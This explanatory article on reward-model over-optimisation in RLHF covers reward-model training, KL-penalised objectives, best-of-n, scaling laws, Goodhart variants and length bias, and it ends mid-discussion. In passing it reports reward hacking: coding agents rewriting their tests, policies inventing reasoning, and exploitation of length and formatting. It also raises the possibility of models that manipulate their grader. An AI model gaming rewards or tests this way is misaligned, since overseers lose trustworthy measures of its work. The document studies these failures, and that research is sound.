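# Reward-model over-optimisation in RLHF: how to detect it, and why actor-critic training is costly

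## What does RLHF optimise, and what counts as over-optimisation?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model towards qualities that people can recognise but struggle to write down as a rule, such as helpfulness or a fitting tone. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will pick. Training then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. OpenAI used this method to build InstructGPT in 2022 and ChatGPT soon after, and other developers widely adopted it.

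The reward model only estimates what people like, and RLHF trains the language model to write answers that score well on that estimate. At first the answers improve as the score rises. Later the score can keep rising while the answers stop improving or get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

A pretrained language model continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. RLHF therefore starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on prompts paired with good answers. The model still learns to predict the next token (a word or part of one), but only its predictions of the answer's tokens count towards the training loss. InstructGPT used roughly 10,000 examples for this step, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026). Developers keep a frozen copy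 of the fine-tuned model, called the reference model, and later measure how far the trained model has drifted from it.

Next, the model writes several answers to one prompt, and human labellers rank them by preference. InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs. Pairs from the same prompt closely resemble each other, and shuffling them through the data made the reward model overfit. The InstructGPT team therefore kept each prompt's pairs together in one batch.

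The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned model with a small extra layer that reads the internal state at the last token and returns a single number. Its training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a labeller prefers A is

P(A over B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

If two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability that the first is preferred is 50%. A one-point lead raises it to 73%, and a two-point lead to 88%. The loss for one pair is −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), and training lowers its average over all pairs. The loss is 0.13 when the model scores the chosen response two points above the rejected one, and 2.13 when it scores it two points below.

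Only the difference between scores enters the formula, so the scores have no natural zero. Adding five to every score leaves every predicted preference unchanged. So does adding a different constant for each prompt, since both answers in a pair share the prompt. A score of 6.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and a 6.2 on a cooking question is no evidence of a better answer than a 3.1 on a tax question. A large gap between two answers' scores predicts that labellers would agree on which is better. It doesn't show that one is much better, because labellers might agree just as firmly about a small but obvious difference. For Llama 2, Meta tried to account for the strength of preference by adding a term to the loss that required a wider margin for stronger preferences. It dropped the term for Llama 3 when the gains shrank with scale.

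### The training objective

In the last stage the language model becomes the policy, meaning a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The policy writes a response y to a prompt x, and the reward model returns a score r(x, y), the proxy reward. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The first term is the average proxy reward over prompts from the training set and responses that the policy generates. In the second term, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model, and the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far π has moved from π_ref. Developers choose the coefficient β. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started, which leaves the optimiser less room to increase the proxy reward.

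For a single prompt the divergence is

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

with the sum running over all possible responses. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose that only two answers are possible and the reference model gives each of them 50%. If training moves the policy to 90% and 10%, the divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5), which comes to 0.37 nats. Now suppose that the reference model gave the first answer only 1%, and training lifts it to 50%. In percentage points the shift is not much bigger, but the divergence is 1.61 nats. The penalty bites hardest where the policy puts weight on text that the reference model would hardly ever write. (The measure is also lopsided. Swap the two distributions in the first example and the result is 0.51.) Real responses are far too numerous to sum over, so training code takes responses sampled from the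 policy and averages the difference between their log-probabilities under the two models.

The policy that maximises the objective multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to one. In the same toy case, if the reference model is evenly split and the first answer scores one point higher, the best policy gives that answer 73% of the time with β at 1 and more than 99.99% of the time with β at 0.1. The one-point lead meant that labellers preferred the first answer about three times in four, but with the smaller β the policy almost always gives it. Lowering β amplifies any error in that lead in the same way.

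The optimiser raises the expected reward by policy gradient. The training code samples responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. It judges whether a score is high by comparing it with a baseline. If four responses score 6.8, 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4, an update proportional to the raw scores would push all four up by nearly the same amount. Subtracting the average of 7.1 pushes the last two up and the first two down. A baseline that depends only on the prompt makes the update much less noisy without changing its expected value, and it also removes the effect of the reward scale's arbitrary zero point. The baseline can be a batch average or the output of another trained network, the critic, as in PPO, the algorithm on which RLHF was built.

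### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a cruder way to optimise against the same score, without reinforcement learning. It draws n responses from the reference model, scores each one, and keeps the highest-scoring. The model's weights don't change, but the selected responses follow a different distribution from the raw ones, so they too have a KL divergence from the reference model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compute this divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n. It is 0.19 nats for n = 2, 1.4 for n = 10, 5.9 for n = 1,000, and about 10 for n = 60,000.

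Best-of-n sampling stays close to the model it samples from, while reinforcement learning can move much further from its starting model because each update builds on the last. Best-of-n takes a lot of compute to run, since every answer requires n generations. It is still useful for research because it applies a known amount of selection pressure, and the results aren't affected by the choice of learning rate or by unstable training.

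### Measuring the gap

To tell whether a policy is over-optimised, we need a measure of its quality other than the reward it was trained on. Measuring small effects at many points in a run would take a great many human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs, then optimised policies against the smaller models. The smaller model's score is the proxy reward, and the large model's score, which the policy never trains on, is the gold reward.

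The arrangement makes it possible to measure "true quality" for any response at any time, but it defines true quality as the gold model's score. The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as the better one, so the labels have none of the disagreement found among real labellers. The arrangement also can't detect what the gold model gets wrong about people's preferences.

Reward scores have no fixed zero, so subtracting one model's raw score from another's would be meaningless. Gao and colleagues therefore shifted every model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, scaled the gold scores to a standard spread, and rescaled each proxy to match the gold model's degree of confidence. After these adjustments, the gap between proxy and gold is the part of the improvement in the proxy score that does not appear in the gold score. The invented numbers below show three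 situations that are easy to confuse.

| Proxy reward | Gold reward | Gap | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | (starting point) |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | The gap grows and quality still rises |
| 3.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Quality has stopped rising |
| 4.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 | Quality falls |

Over-optimisation begins when further gains in proxy reward no longer bring gains in gold reward, which happens after the second row of the table. A growing gap between the two rewards is not by itself a reason to stop training, because the answers may still be improving. Even a proxy equal to true quality plus random error would overestimate the quality of the answers it scores highest, since selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. When gold reward plateaus, the policy keeps drifting from the reference model and using compute without improving, and a noisy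 measure of quality can make the plateau look like slow progress.

Researchers often use the term "over-optimisation" more loosely than this. Gao and colleagues sometimes measure it by the size of the gap, so a run can be over-optimised to some degree while it is still improving. Lambert quotes a definition that requires the true objective to improve and then worsen. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) treats over-optimisation as more or less another name for reward hacking, in which the policy raises its score while degrading what the developers wanted. Researchers can therefore agree on every measurement from a run and still disagree about whether it went too far.

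### Overfitting and cheating

Over-optimisation differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new ones, judged by the same measure. In over-optimisation, the policy scores higher on new prompts as well as old ones, but the higher scores no longer reflect better answers. Lambert gives the example of verbose, confident-sounding answers that score well but are no more helpful than before.

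*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open post-training recipe, includes a reward-model score on prompts kept out of training, taken every five steps. Plotting this score can expose overfitting to the training prompts. But if the scores come from the reward model that the policy is training against, the curve will keep rising even as the policy over-optimises.

Cheating on a verifiable reward is a different problem from exploiting a learned reward model. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether the final answer to a sum is correct or whether a program passes its tests. The check may be perfectly accurate but cover only part of the task. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe policies that guess the right answer and invent the reasoning, and coding agents that rewrite the tests. They group these cases with reward-model exploitation because they see every evaluator as a simplified stand-in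 for what people want. That diagnosis seems right, but the two problems need different fixes. More preference data may improve a learned reward model over a wide range of responses, but it doesn't stop an agent from rewriting its own tests. That requires removing the agent's write access to them.

### Where learned reward models remain

Much of the reinforcement learning developers now do uses no learned reward model. Lambert recounts that DeepSeek trained R1 in a long stage on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, and used reward models for general preferences only in the final, mixed stage. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a similar order. The main stage uses verifiable rewards across many environments, the next trains on software engineering tasks, and RLHF follows to improve instruction-following, robustness and the general quality of interaction.

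RLHF can do harm even when it comes late in training. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), running RLHF both with and without the model's written-out reasoning slightly improved some benchmark scores, but it hurt instruction-following so much that the model could not fully recover the gains from the earlier stage of training on verifiable rewards. NVIDIA's team kept to RLHF with reasoning only.

Reward models have also been changing. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) keeps rules and test cases for tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, it replaces the single-number reward model with a generative one, a language model that reasons about a response before grading it. DeepSeek's grader is guided by a written rubric and is the policy itself, which reinforcement learning also trains to grade. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) also uses a generative reward model for chat, which compares each response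 with a fixed response from another company's model and averages the grades on several rubrics.

It is not settled whether generative reward models make over-optimisation less likely. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which they generalise better than Bradley-Terry models, with less risk of reward hacking, while Lambert finds that they tend to trail existing reward models on the usual benchmarks. Both could be true, because those benchmarks measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, which is a separate property from resistance to an optimiser. Not everyone has switched to generative reward models. The final stage of *Rufus-Air* (September 2026) is still reinforcement learning against the raw score of an openly available reward model, with a length penalty, and the released model is the checkpoint from iteration 29 of that run.

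## How does true quality change as the policy is pushed harder?

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI, 2020) used human judges to measure over-optimisation in summarising Reddit posts in under 48 tokens. The researchers used PPO to train a series of policies against one reward model with 1.3 billion parameters, varying the KL coefficient β from one policy to the next. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with those the original posters had written.

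Labellers chose the policy's summaries more often after a little optimisation, but less often as optimisation continued, even though the reward model scored them higher. At the far end of the range, the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. One of the most heavily optimised policies had moved 250 nats from the reference model. Spread over 48 tokens, that is more than five nats per token, so a typical token was about 180 times more likely under the policy than under the reference model. For its main results, the team used two policies, at 14 and 18 nats from the reference model.

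Stiennon's team ran best-of-n, with n up to 2,048, against three learned reward models and against ROUGE, a cruder proxy. ROUGE is a standard metric for summaries that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with a reference text. Quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level under ROUGE than under the learned reward models.

### Two laws

Gao and colleagues fitted formulas to curves like these using the synthetic set-up described earlier, with a gold reward model in place of the labellers. The policy in most runs was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on InstructGPT's demonstrations. They optimised the policy against each proxy both with PPO and with best-of-n, and set the KL penalty to zero in all but one set of PPO runs. They then plotted gold reward against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy.

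Early gains lie close to a straight line when the horizontal axis is d, the square root of the KL divergence. When a policy differs from the reference model by a slight reweighting towards high-scoring responses, doubling the strength of the reweighting roughly doubles the change in average reward and quadruples the KL divergence, so d also roughly doubles.

Further out the line bends, and differently for the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold reward R, measured from the starting policy:

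best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

In both, a is the gain per unit of distance and b is how quickly that gain erodes. They attribute the two coefficients to different kinds of error in the reward model, which the next section covers. Each method has its own a and b, which depend on the reward model's size and training data.

The best-of-n law is better supported than the reinforcement-learning law. Gao and colleagues chose its form using data only up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats), the new points matched the formula. For reinforcement learning, they chose the form by trying several on the curves they already had, then checked that a fit to the early part of a run extended to the later part. This form can't be right at the very start, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches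 zero. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) fixes that, but it made the extrapolations substantially worse. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward, though it rises roughly linearly with d.

### Where quality peaks

Each law implies a best distance, which follows from setting the slope of the curve to zero.

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold reward is a − 2b · d, so the reward peaks at d = a/(2b) with a value of a²/(4b). The curve is symmetric about its peak, so all the gain is gone at d = a/b, which is twice the peak's distance and four times its KL.

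For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b · log d − b. It reaches zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak lies at

d = exp(a/b − 1).

Substituting this value into the law reduces the bracket to b, so the peak height is b times d. The gain falls more slowly after the peak here, reaching zero only at d = exp(a/b), about 2.7 times the peak's distance and 7.4 times its KL.

The coefficients in the table below are made up for illustration. The two pairs were chosen separately, so heights can't be meaningfully compared between columns.

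| | Best-of-n (a = 1, b = 0.2) | Reinforcement learning (a = 1, b = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | 2.5 | about 4.5 |
| KL at the peak | 6.25 nats (n about 1,400) | about 20 nats |
| Gold reward at the peak | 1.25 | about 1.8 |
| KL at which the gain is gone | 25 nats (n about 200 billion) | about 148 nats |

With these numbers, it is hard to over-optimise with best-of-n. Ten samples give 72% of the greatest possible gain in true quality, and a hundred give 94%. At n = 60,000, more than forty times the n at which quality peaks, the gain is still 93% of the maximum. Anyone using an ordinary n would run out of time or compute long before losing much quality.

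For reinforcement learning, the gold-reward curve has a broad peak. The example policy has 95% of the best gold reward at half the peak's KL, and still has about 92% at double the peak's KL. Stopping early therefore loses little gold reward, but the peak is hard to locate with a noisy measure of quality. Predicting it in advance is even harder, because the formula for the peak's KL has b inside an exponential. If b were 0.3 instead of 0.4, the peak would move from 20 nats to about 106. A modest error in fitting b to the early part of a run could therefore make the predicted KL several times too high or too low.

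### The KL of best-of-n

The table converts KL into n with the formula from the previous section, log n − (n − 1)/n. To derive it, let u be the probability that a random response from the model scores below a given one. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, its density is n · u^(n−1), which is highest near 1. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density, which is log n + (n − 1) · E[log u]. The average of log u for the best of n draws is −1/n, which gives the formula.

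The argument assumes that the model never writes the same response twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general the formula gives only an upper bound on the divergence. For example, suppose a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-n picks the better output with probability 1 − 1/2^n, so the true divergence can never exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. At n = 10 the formula gives 1.40 nats, about twice the true figure.

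The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely response is far below one. That is a safe assumption for a page of prose but not for a one-word answer, especially at n = 60,000, where n² is 3.6 billion. The best-of-n law still holds as a relation between gold reward and n, because the formula always rises with n, but the correction matters to anyone who reads the horizontal axis as a true distance.

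### What moves the peak

A policy can be optimised further against a larger reward model before true quality peaks. Gao and colleagues held the policy and the 90,000 training comparisons fixed and varied only the size of the reward model. Both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, they could use the same value of a for every size, with only b falling as the reward model grew. By the peak formula, a larger reward model then moves the peak further out and higher without changing the early slope.

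More preference data also helps, once there are more than about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did barely better than chance, and optimising against them gained little. Training on the same data four times made no difference, but a single pass over four times as much data did substantially better, so the shortage was of distinct comparisons. Above the threshold, every reward model improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. But Gao and colleagues found no simple rule relating the amount of data to a and b.

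Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply such a rule for the height of the peak. Their gold reward model has 70 billion parameters and their proxies, built on Alibaba's Qwen3 models, have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts. The highest gold reward that each proxy could deliver grew with the square root of the logarithm of M, the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy this curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, against 80% for a curve in the square root of M. (Plain log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, so the exact form is less secure than the general slowness.)

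Improving quality this way takes a lot of data. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies the data by 500 but raises the square root of log M by only 40%. The fit starts at 600 comparisons, well below the earlier threshold of 2,000, so that threshold may reflect the GPT-3 models of the time more than preference data in general.

The same paper gives a theoretical argument for the shape. It treats responses as independent draws from a bell curve of true quality with standard deviation σ. A policy within K nats of the reference model can then gain at most σ · √(2K), however good its information. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, so picking the best response relevant to a prompt can't gain much more than σ · √(2 log M). The lower of the two limits applies, which suggests letting the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. The gold scores in the experiment were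 lopsided, but the rule still fitted. It also held when label noise flipped a third of the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule on best-of-n and on an idealised reweighting of sampled responses, and they leave policy training and human labels to future work.

Policy size made little difference to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a higher gold reward and gained less from optimisation. Gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL for both, and the gap between proxy and gold was almost the same, even though a more capable model might be expected to find the reward model's weak points sooner. Both policies were GPT-3 models that could not plan to manipulate their grader, and Gao and colleagues warn that the laws may break down for models that can.

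### Why KL cannot compare optimisers

Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to reduce it through over-optimisation. A PPO policy and a best-of-n policy that both sit at 10 nats have therefore not been pushed equally hard, so KL is not a universal measure of optimisation pressure.

Best-of-n increases KL only by selecting on score, whereas reinforcement learning also changes the policy in ways that don't affect the score. Suppose that a policy comes to open every answer with a phrase that the reference model would use 1% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged. This adds 4.6 nats of KL, even if the phrase affects neither the proxy reward nor the true reward. Best-of-270 has about the same KL, but it would have changed the quality of the answers a good deal. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behavior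 a lot while adding very little KL.

The two methods also accumulate KL at different rates. KL grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, so each doubling of the samples adds at most 0.69 nats. It grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in PPO without a KL penalty. A KL at which best-of-n was still safe is therefore weak evidence that a PPO run is safe at the same KL, and a limit tuned for one training algorithm may not suit another.

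Proxy reward is a better common scale for comparing PPO with best-of-n. Plotted against it, their gold curves look much more alike, though not identical. PPO at first showed the larger gap between proxy and gold, then reached a higher gold peak. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarisation work, human judges likewise found that PPO and best-of-n policies with the same average reward wrote summaries of similar quality, although the PPO policies were further from the reference model.

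### How far the laws reach

These results come largely from one experimental setup. Every model, including the gold reward model, came from the GPT-3 family, so the proxy and gold models may have shared errors that a human judge would not make. The prompts came from InstructGPT, though Gao and colleagues saw visually similar curves in a second environment, built for answering questions with a web browser. They ran PPO mostly on default settings and almost always without the KL penalty that RLHF normally includes.

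The synthetic gold standard used to measure quality in the experiment can itself misjudge answers. For a riddle asking what is full of holes but still holds water, best-of-10 selected "A sponge", which is correct and had a gold reward of 0.48. Best-of-100 selected a passage about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy reward but a gold reward of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the selected answer was about potholes, and its gold reward was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The laws describe averages over many prompts, where such errors partly cancel, but an error that the gold model makes consistently would not cancel.

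*Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) supports the best-of-n law with a mathematical derivation and human ratings. It derives that, when outputs are reweighted slightly towards high proxy scores, the true gain is A · √KL + B · KL plus smaller terms. This matches the best-of-n law with A = a and B = −b. A depends on how closely proxy and true quality move together, and B on whether that relation weakens among the high scorers. Choi, Nam and Lee estimated both from some of the items in sets of summaries, translations and stories that several people had rated, and the formula predicted the gains on the remaining items better than a straight line did. The ratings support this shape only up to 0.10 nats, which is below even the 0.19 nats of best-of-2. A negative B in this range shows that the gain is slowing, but not that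 true quality will eventually fall.

*RePO* (2025), which trains a policy directly on preference pairs, gives weaker support for the reinforcement-learning law. It fits the same formula to win rates judged by GPT-4, but replaces d with the margin by which the policy favours preferred responses over rejected ones. The fit therefore supports the shape of the curve, but not its dependence on KL.

Some recent runs do show a real fall in quality, with rewards quite unlike the original ones. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained 4-billion-parameter policies to write stories, using judges that compare two stories and name the better one. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge supplied the gold standard as Elo ratings, which summarise many pairwise contests. Under one trained judge that reasoned before its verdict, the policy climbed to 803 and then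 dropped to 501 by step 460, behind a policy trained with an off-the-shelf judge, which was then at 542. On the usual Elo scale, a 300-point drop means the earlier version would beat the later one about 85% of the time. The paper did not fit a KL law, and a limited check with another learned judge was inconclusive overall.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports a similar case with a reward based on a written list of criteria. On medical questions unlike those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. In a science setting, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

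In other runs, true quality levels off. *APLOT* (2025) reports best-of-n tests with a 27-billion-parameter gold model, in which gold scores for several standard reward models plateaued or declined beyond 2 nats (roughly best-of-19), while scores for the paper's own reward model kept rising across the range. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gold reward under reinforcement learning stopped rising and stayed nearly flat, which the paper attributes to the KL penalty.

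True quality does not necessarily fall as the policy is pushed harder. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), a review, describes an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which selecting responses with an imperfect proxy can make quality rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the proxy's errors favour the responses that optimisation selects.

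A plateau can also be consistent with the law for reinforcement learning. The law's curve has a broad peak that looks flat if the policy stops there, and a KL penalty tends to stop a policy at some point. Distinguishing a true plateau from a broad peak requires pushing the policy further. A single exploratory run in the rent-seeking experiment did this with a looser penalty, and the gold reward dropped further from its peak.

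## Why does a reward model that predicts preferences well get exploited?

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which it gives the preferred response the higher score. Accuracy is a poor guide to how good a policy trained against that score will be. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and found that reward models of similar accuracy could produce quite different policies. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, reports that scores on it and on other benchmarks correlate well with best-of-n results but poorly with PPO results.

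A reward model's accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, but training shifts the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including responses it scores highly by mistake. Even if such mistakes are rare in the fixed set, the responses that exploit them can come to make up a large share of the policy's output.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this can happen. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In the regressional variant, selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. In the extremal variant, optimisation produces responses unlike those on which the score was reliable. In the causal variant, the score depends on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it. In the adversarial variant, an agent games the measure on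 purpose. Several variants often operate at once.

### Selection on noise

Suppose that the proxy reward is X + Z, where X is true quality and Z is an error unrelated to it. If both follow bell curves, then on average

gold gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

with both gains measured from the starting average. The fraction is the slope of the best prediction of X from X + Z, which equals their covariance divided by the variance of X + Z. Since Z is unrelated to X, the covariance is just Var(X). Gao and colleagues prove the formula and show that it also holds approximately for small, bounded errors of other shapes.

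With variances of 1 for quality and 0.25 for error, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8. Responses that score 2 points above average are 1.6 points better on average, and those that score 5 points above average are 4 points better. The shortfall grows from 0.4 to 1, but quality keeps rising. With a much worse reward model, whose error variance is 4, quality would still rise by a fifth of every proxy gain. Gold reward plotted against proxy reward is a straight upward line because the fraction is always positive and doesn't depend on how far the policy has been optimised.

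In terms of accuracy, the first of these reward models would order about 85% of random pairs correctly and the second about 65%. If noise of this kind were the only problem, even the second would be safe to optimise against, if inefficient. Gao and colleagues saw gold reward fall, so they concluded that their reward models had either errors that break the formula's assumptions or another kind of failure as well. (Errors with heavy tails, where huge mistakes are not vanishingly rare, can make further optimisation harmful, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove.)

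*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that selection on noise is the easiest of the four to beat, because Bayesian reasoning can correct for it. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no one can avoid it. I think the two claims are compatible. Multiplying every proxy gain by 0.8 gives an unbiased forecast of quality, but it leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so the optimiser still picks the same ones.

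### Outside the training data

A reward model can be perfectly accurate on familiar responses and still mislead a policy badly. Suppose the true quality of an answer depends only on its length and equals w − 0.1w², where w is the length in hundreds of words. Quality peaks at 2.5 at 500 words and falls back to zero at 1,000. If all the training answers have at most 200 words, quality rises almost linearly with length over that range, and a reward model that learns the rule 0.8w orders every pair correctly. A policy trained against this reward model will write longer and longer answers, and at 1,000 words it will receive a score of 8 for an answer whose quality is zero.

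Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. A simple rule fits the observed range, but selection pushes towards the region where the rule's missing terms matter. They distinguish this from a change of regime, in which the relationship itself is different beyond some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it can tolerate. More data from ordinary days would not reveal that fault.

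Gao and colleagues use answer length as their example too, having seen optimised policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. They expect extrapolation errors to cause most of the fall in gold reward in their experiments. In their scaling laws, b would mostly reflect these errors, while selection on noise would reduce the initial gain a below the slope of the proxy score. On this interpretation, b shrinks in larger reward models because they extrapolate better. The interpretation is plausible given the fitted curves, but they did not separate the two kinds of error experimentally.

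### Features that accompany quality

Length can also mislead a reward model without any extrapolation. Suppose informative answers tend to be both longer and better. A reward model can then predict preferences well from length alone, but a policy can raise its score by adding uninformative words, which doesn't improve its answers. Gao and colleagues would expect the resulting curves to look much like those from selection on noise.

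Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish between selecting and intervening. Best-of-n selects among answers that the original model already writes, and the longer ones among those may still be more informative. Reinforcement learning intervenes by changing how the answers are produced, so it can make them longer without making them more informative. A correlation that holds under best-of-n may therefore fail under PPO, which is one possible reason why benchmark accuracy predicts best-of-n results better than PPO results.

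Much of the apparent progress in early RLHF came from longer responses. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) studied three settings and found that length accounted for most of the improvement in reward. Even a reward based purely on length reproduced most of RLHF's gains over the fine-tuned starting models. Singhal traced the problem mainly to the reward models, which pick up length biases in the preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate length with thoroughness.

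Formatting can be exploited similarly. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) reports strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis in human evaluators, GPT-4 and top-ranking reward models. Adding less than 1% biased data was enough to bias a reward model significantly. Both best-of-n and a method that trains repeatedly on fresh preference pairs easily exploited such biases, because an answer's format is usually easier to change than its quality.

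If human evaluators choose the answer with more bullet points, a reward model that scores that answer higher predicts their preferences correctly. The mistake is treating those choices as the goal. Gao and colleagues describe this as a separate source of over-optimisation, which their experiments could not capture because a gold model produced all the labels. Their example is a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball, which predicting the same judgements more accurately would not have prevented.

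### Which errors a policy finds

The policy does not exploit every error in the reward model. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) work out which errors matter in a simplified setting with one prompt, exact gradients and a policy simpler than a neural network. In the simplest case, training raises a response's logit (the raw number behind its probability) at a rate equal to its current probability times its advantage (how far its reward exceeds the policy's average). The logit of a mediocre response with probability 0.5 and advantage 0.2 therefore rises at a rate of 0.1, while that of an excellent response with probability 0.01 and advantage 1 rises at only 0.01.

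A wrong score does little harm if it is still below the policy's starting average, since training generally makes that response less likely anyway. It also does little harm if the policy almost never produces the response. Underrating a likely but mediocre response can even help, because it can stop the policy from settling on that response and so speed up the search for a better one.

Shang and colleagues' guarantee that an error on a rare response has little effect applies only if the response's initial probability is below a threshold, and that threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. This condition is only sufficient, so rare errors may stay harmless for longer than the guarantee covers. But the shrinking threshold suggests why a reward model could look fine early in a run and cause trouble later.

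Shang and colleagues also built versions of accuracy that weight each mistake by its likely harm to a given policy. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted results after RLHF better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation could still be weak. One difficulty is that the same reward model may train one policy well and another badly.

### Two equally accurate reward models

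In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang and colleagues trained policies against two equally accurate reward models, and the policies learned opposite bad habits. In their economic analogy, the policy is a firm, the proxy reward model is its regulator, and rent is proxy reward without corresponding gold reward.

The policies and proxies came from three families of open models, Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2, and each had 1 to 2 billion parameters. All the proxies learned from the same pool of preference pairs, to which each family contributed equally. The gold reward was the average score of two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. Language-model judges from a fourth family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs.

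The Qwen proxy was the most accurate when all the proxies had equal data, so the team trained it on only 3,000 pairs to match the others' accuracy. The Qwen and Llama proxies used in the reinforcement-learning runs each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. The team ran these with RLOO, a critic-free method whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses to the same prompt. They trained all four pairings of Qwen and Llama as policy and proxy for 600 steps with a KL penalty. They used OLMo only in the best-of-n tests.

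The main measure is the capture index:

capture index = 1 − (gold gain / proxy gain),

with both gains in standard deviations. If the proxy rises by 2 and gold by 1.2, the index is 0.4, so 40% of the proxy gain has nothing behind it. An index above 1 means that quality has fallen. The table gives the index at the end of training, along with results from two sets of test questions. One set asked about 300 things that do not exist, such as the provisions of an invented "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014". The other asked 300 ordinary factual questions.

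| Policy | Proxy | Capture index | Invents details about nonexistent things | Leaves factual questions unanswered | Answers them correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | none (before RL) | – | 83% | 10% | 41% |
| Llama | none (before RL) | – | 95% | 21% | 35% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.41 | 97% | 10% | 35% |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.61 | 100% | 10% | 30% |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.43 | 17% | 67% | 21% |
| Llama | Llama | 0.66 | 30% | 98% | 2% |

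Between 41% and 66% of the final proxy gain was therefore unbacked, while gold reward levelled off. Selection on noise can't account for this alone, because it predicts an index that stays constant through a run. The proxies' scores had a correlation of about 0.71 with gold reward, which by the noise formula would put the index near 0.29 throughout. In the first Qwen-on-Qwen run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600. (The comparison is rough, since a correlation over a whole pool of responses need not hold among answers to one prompt.)

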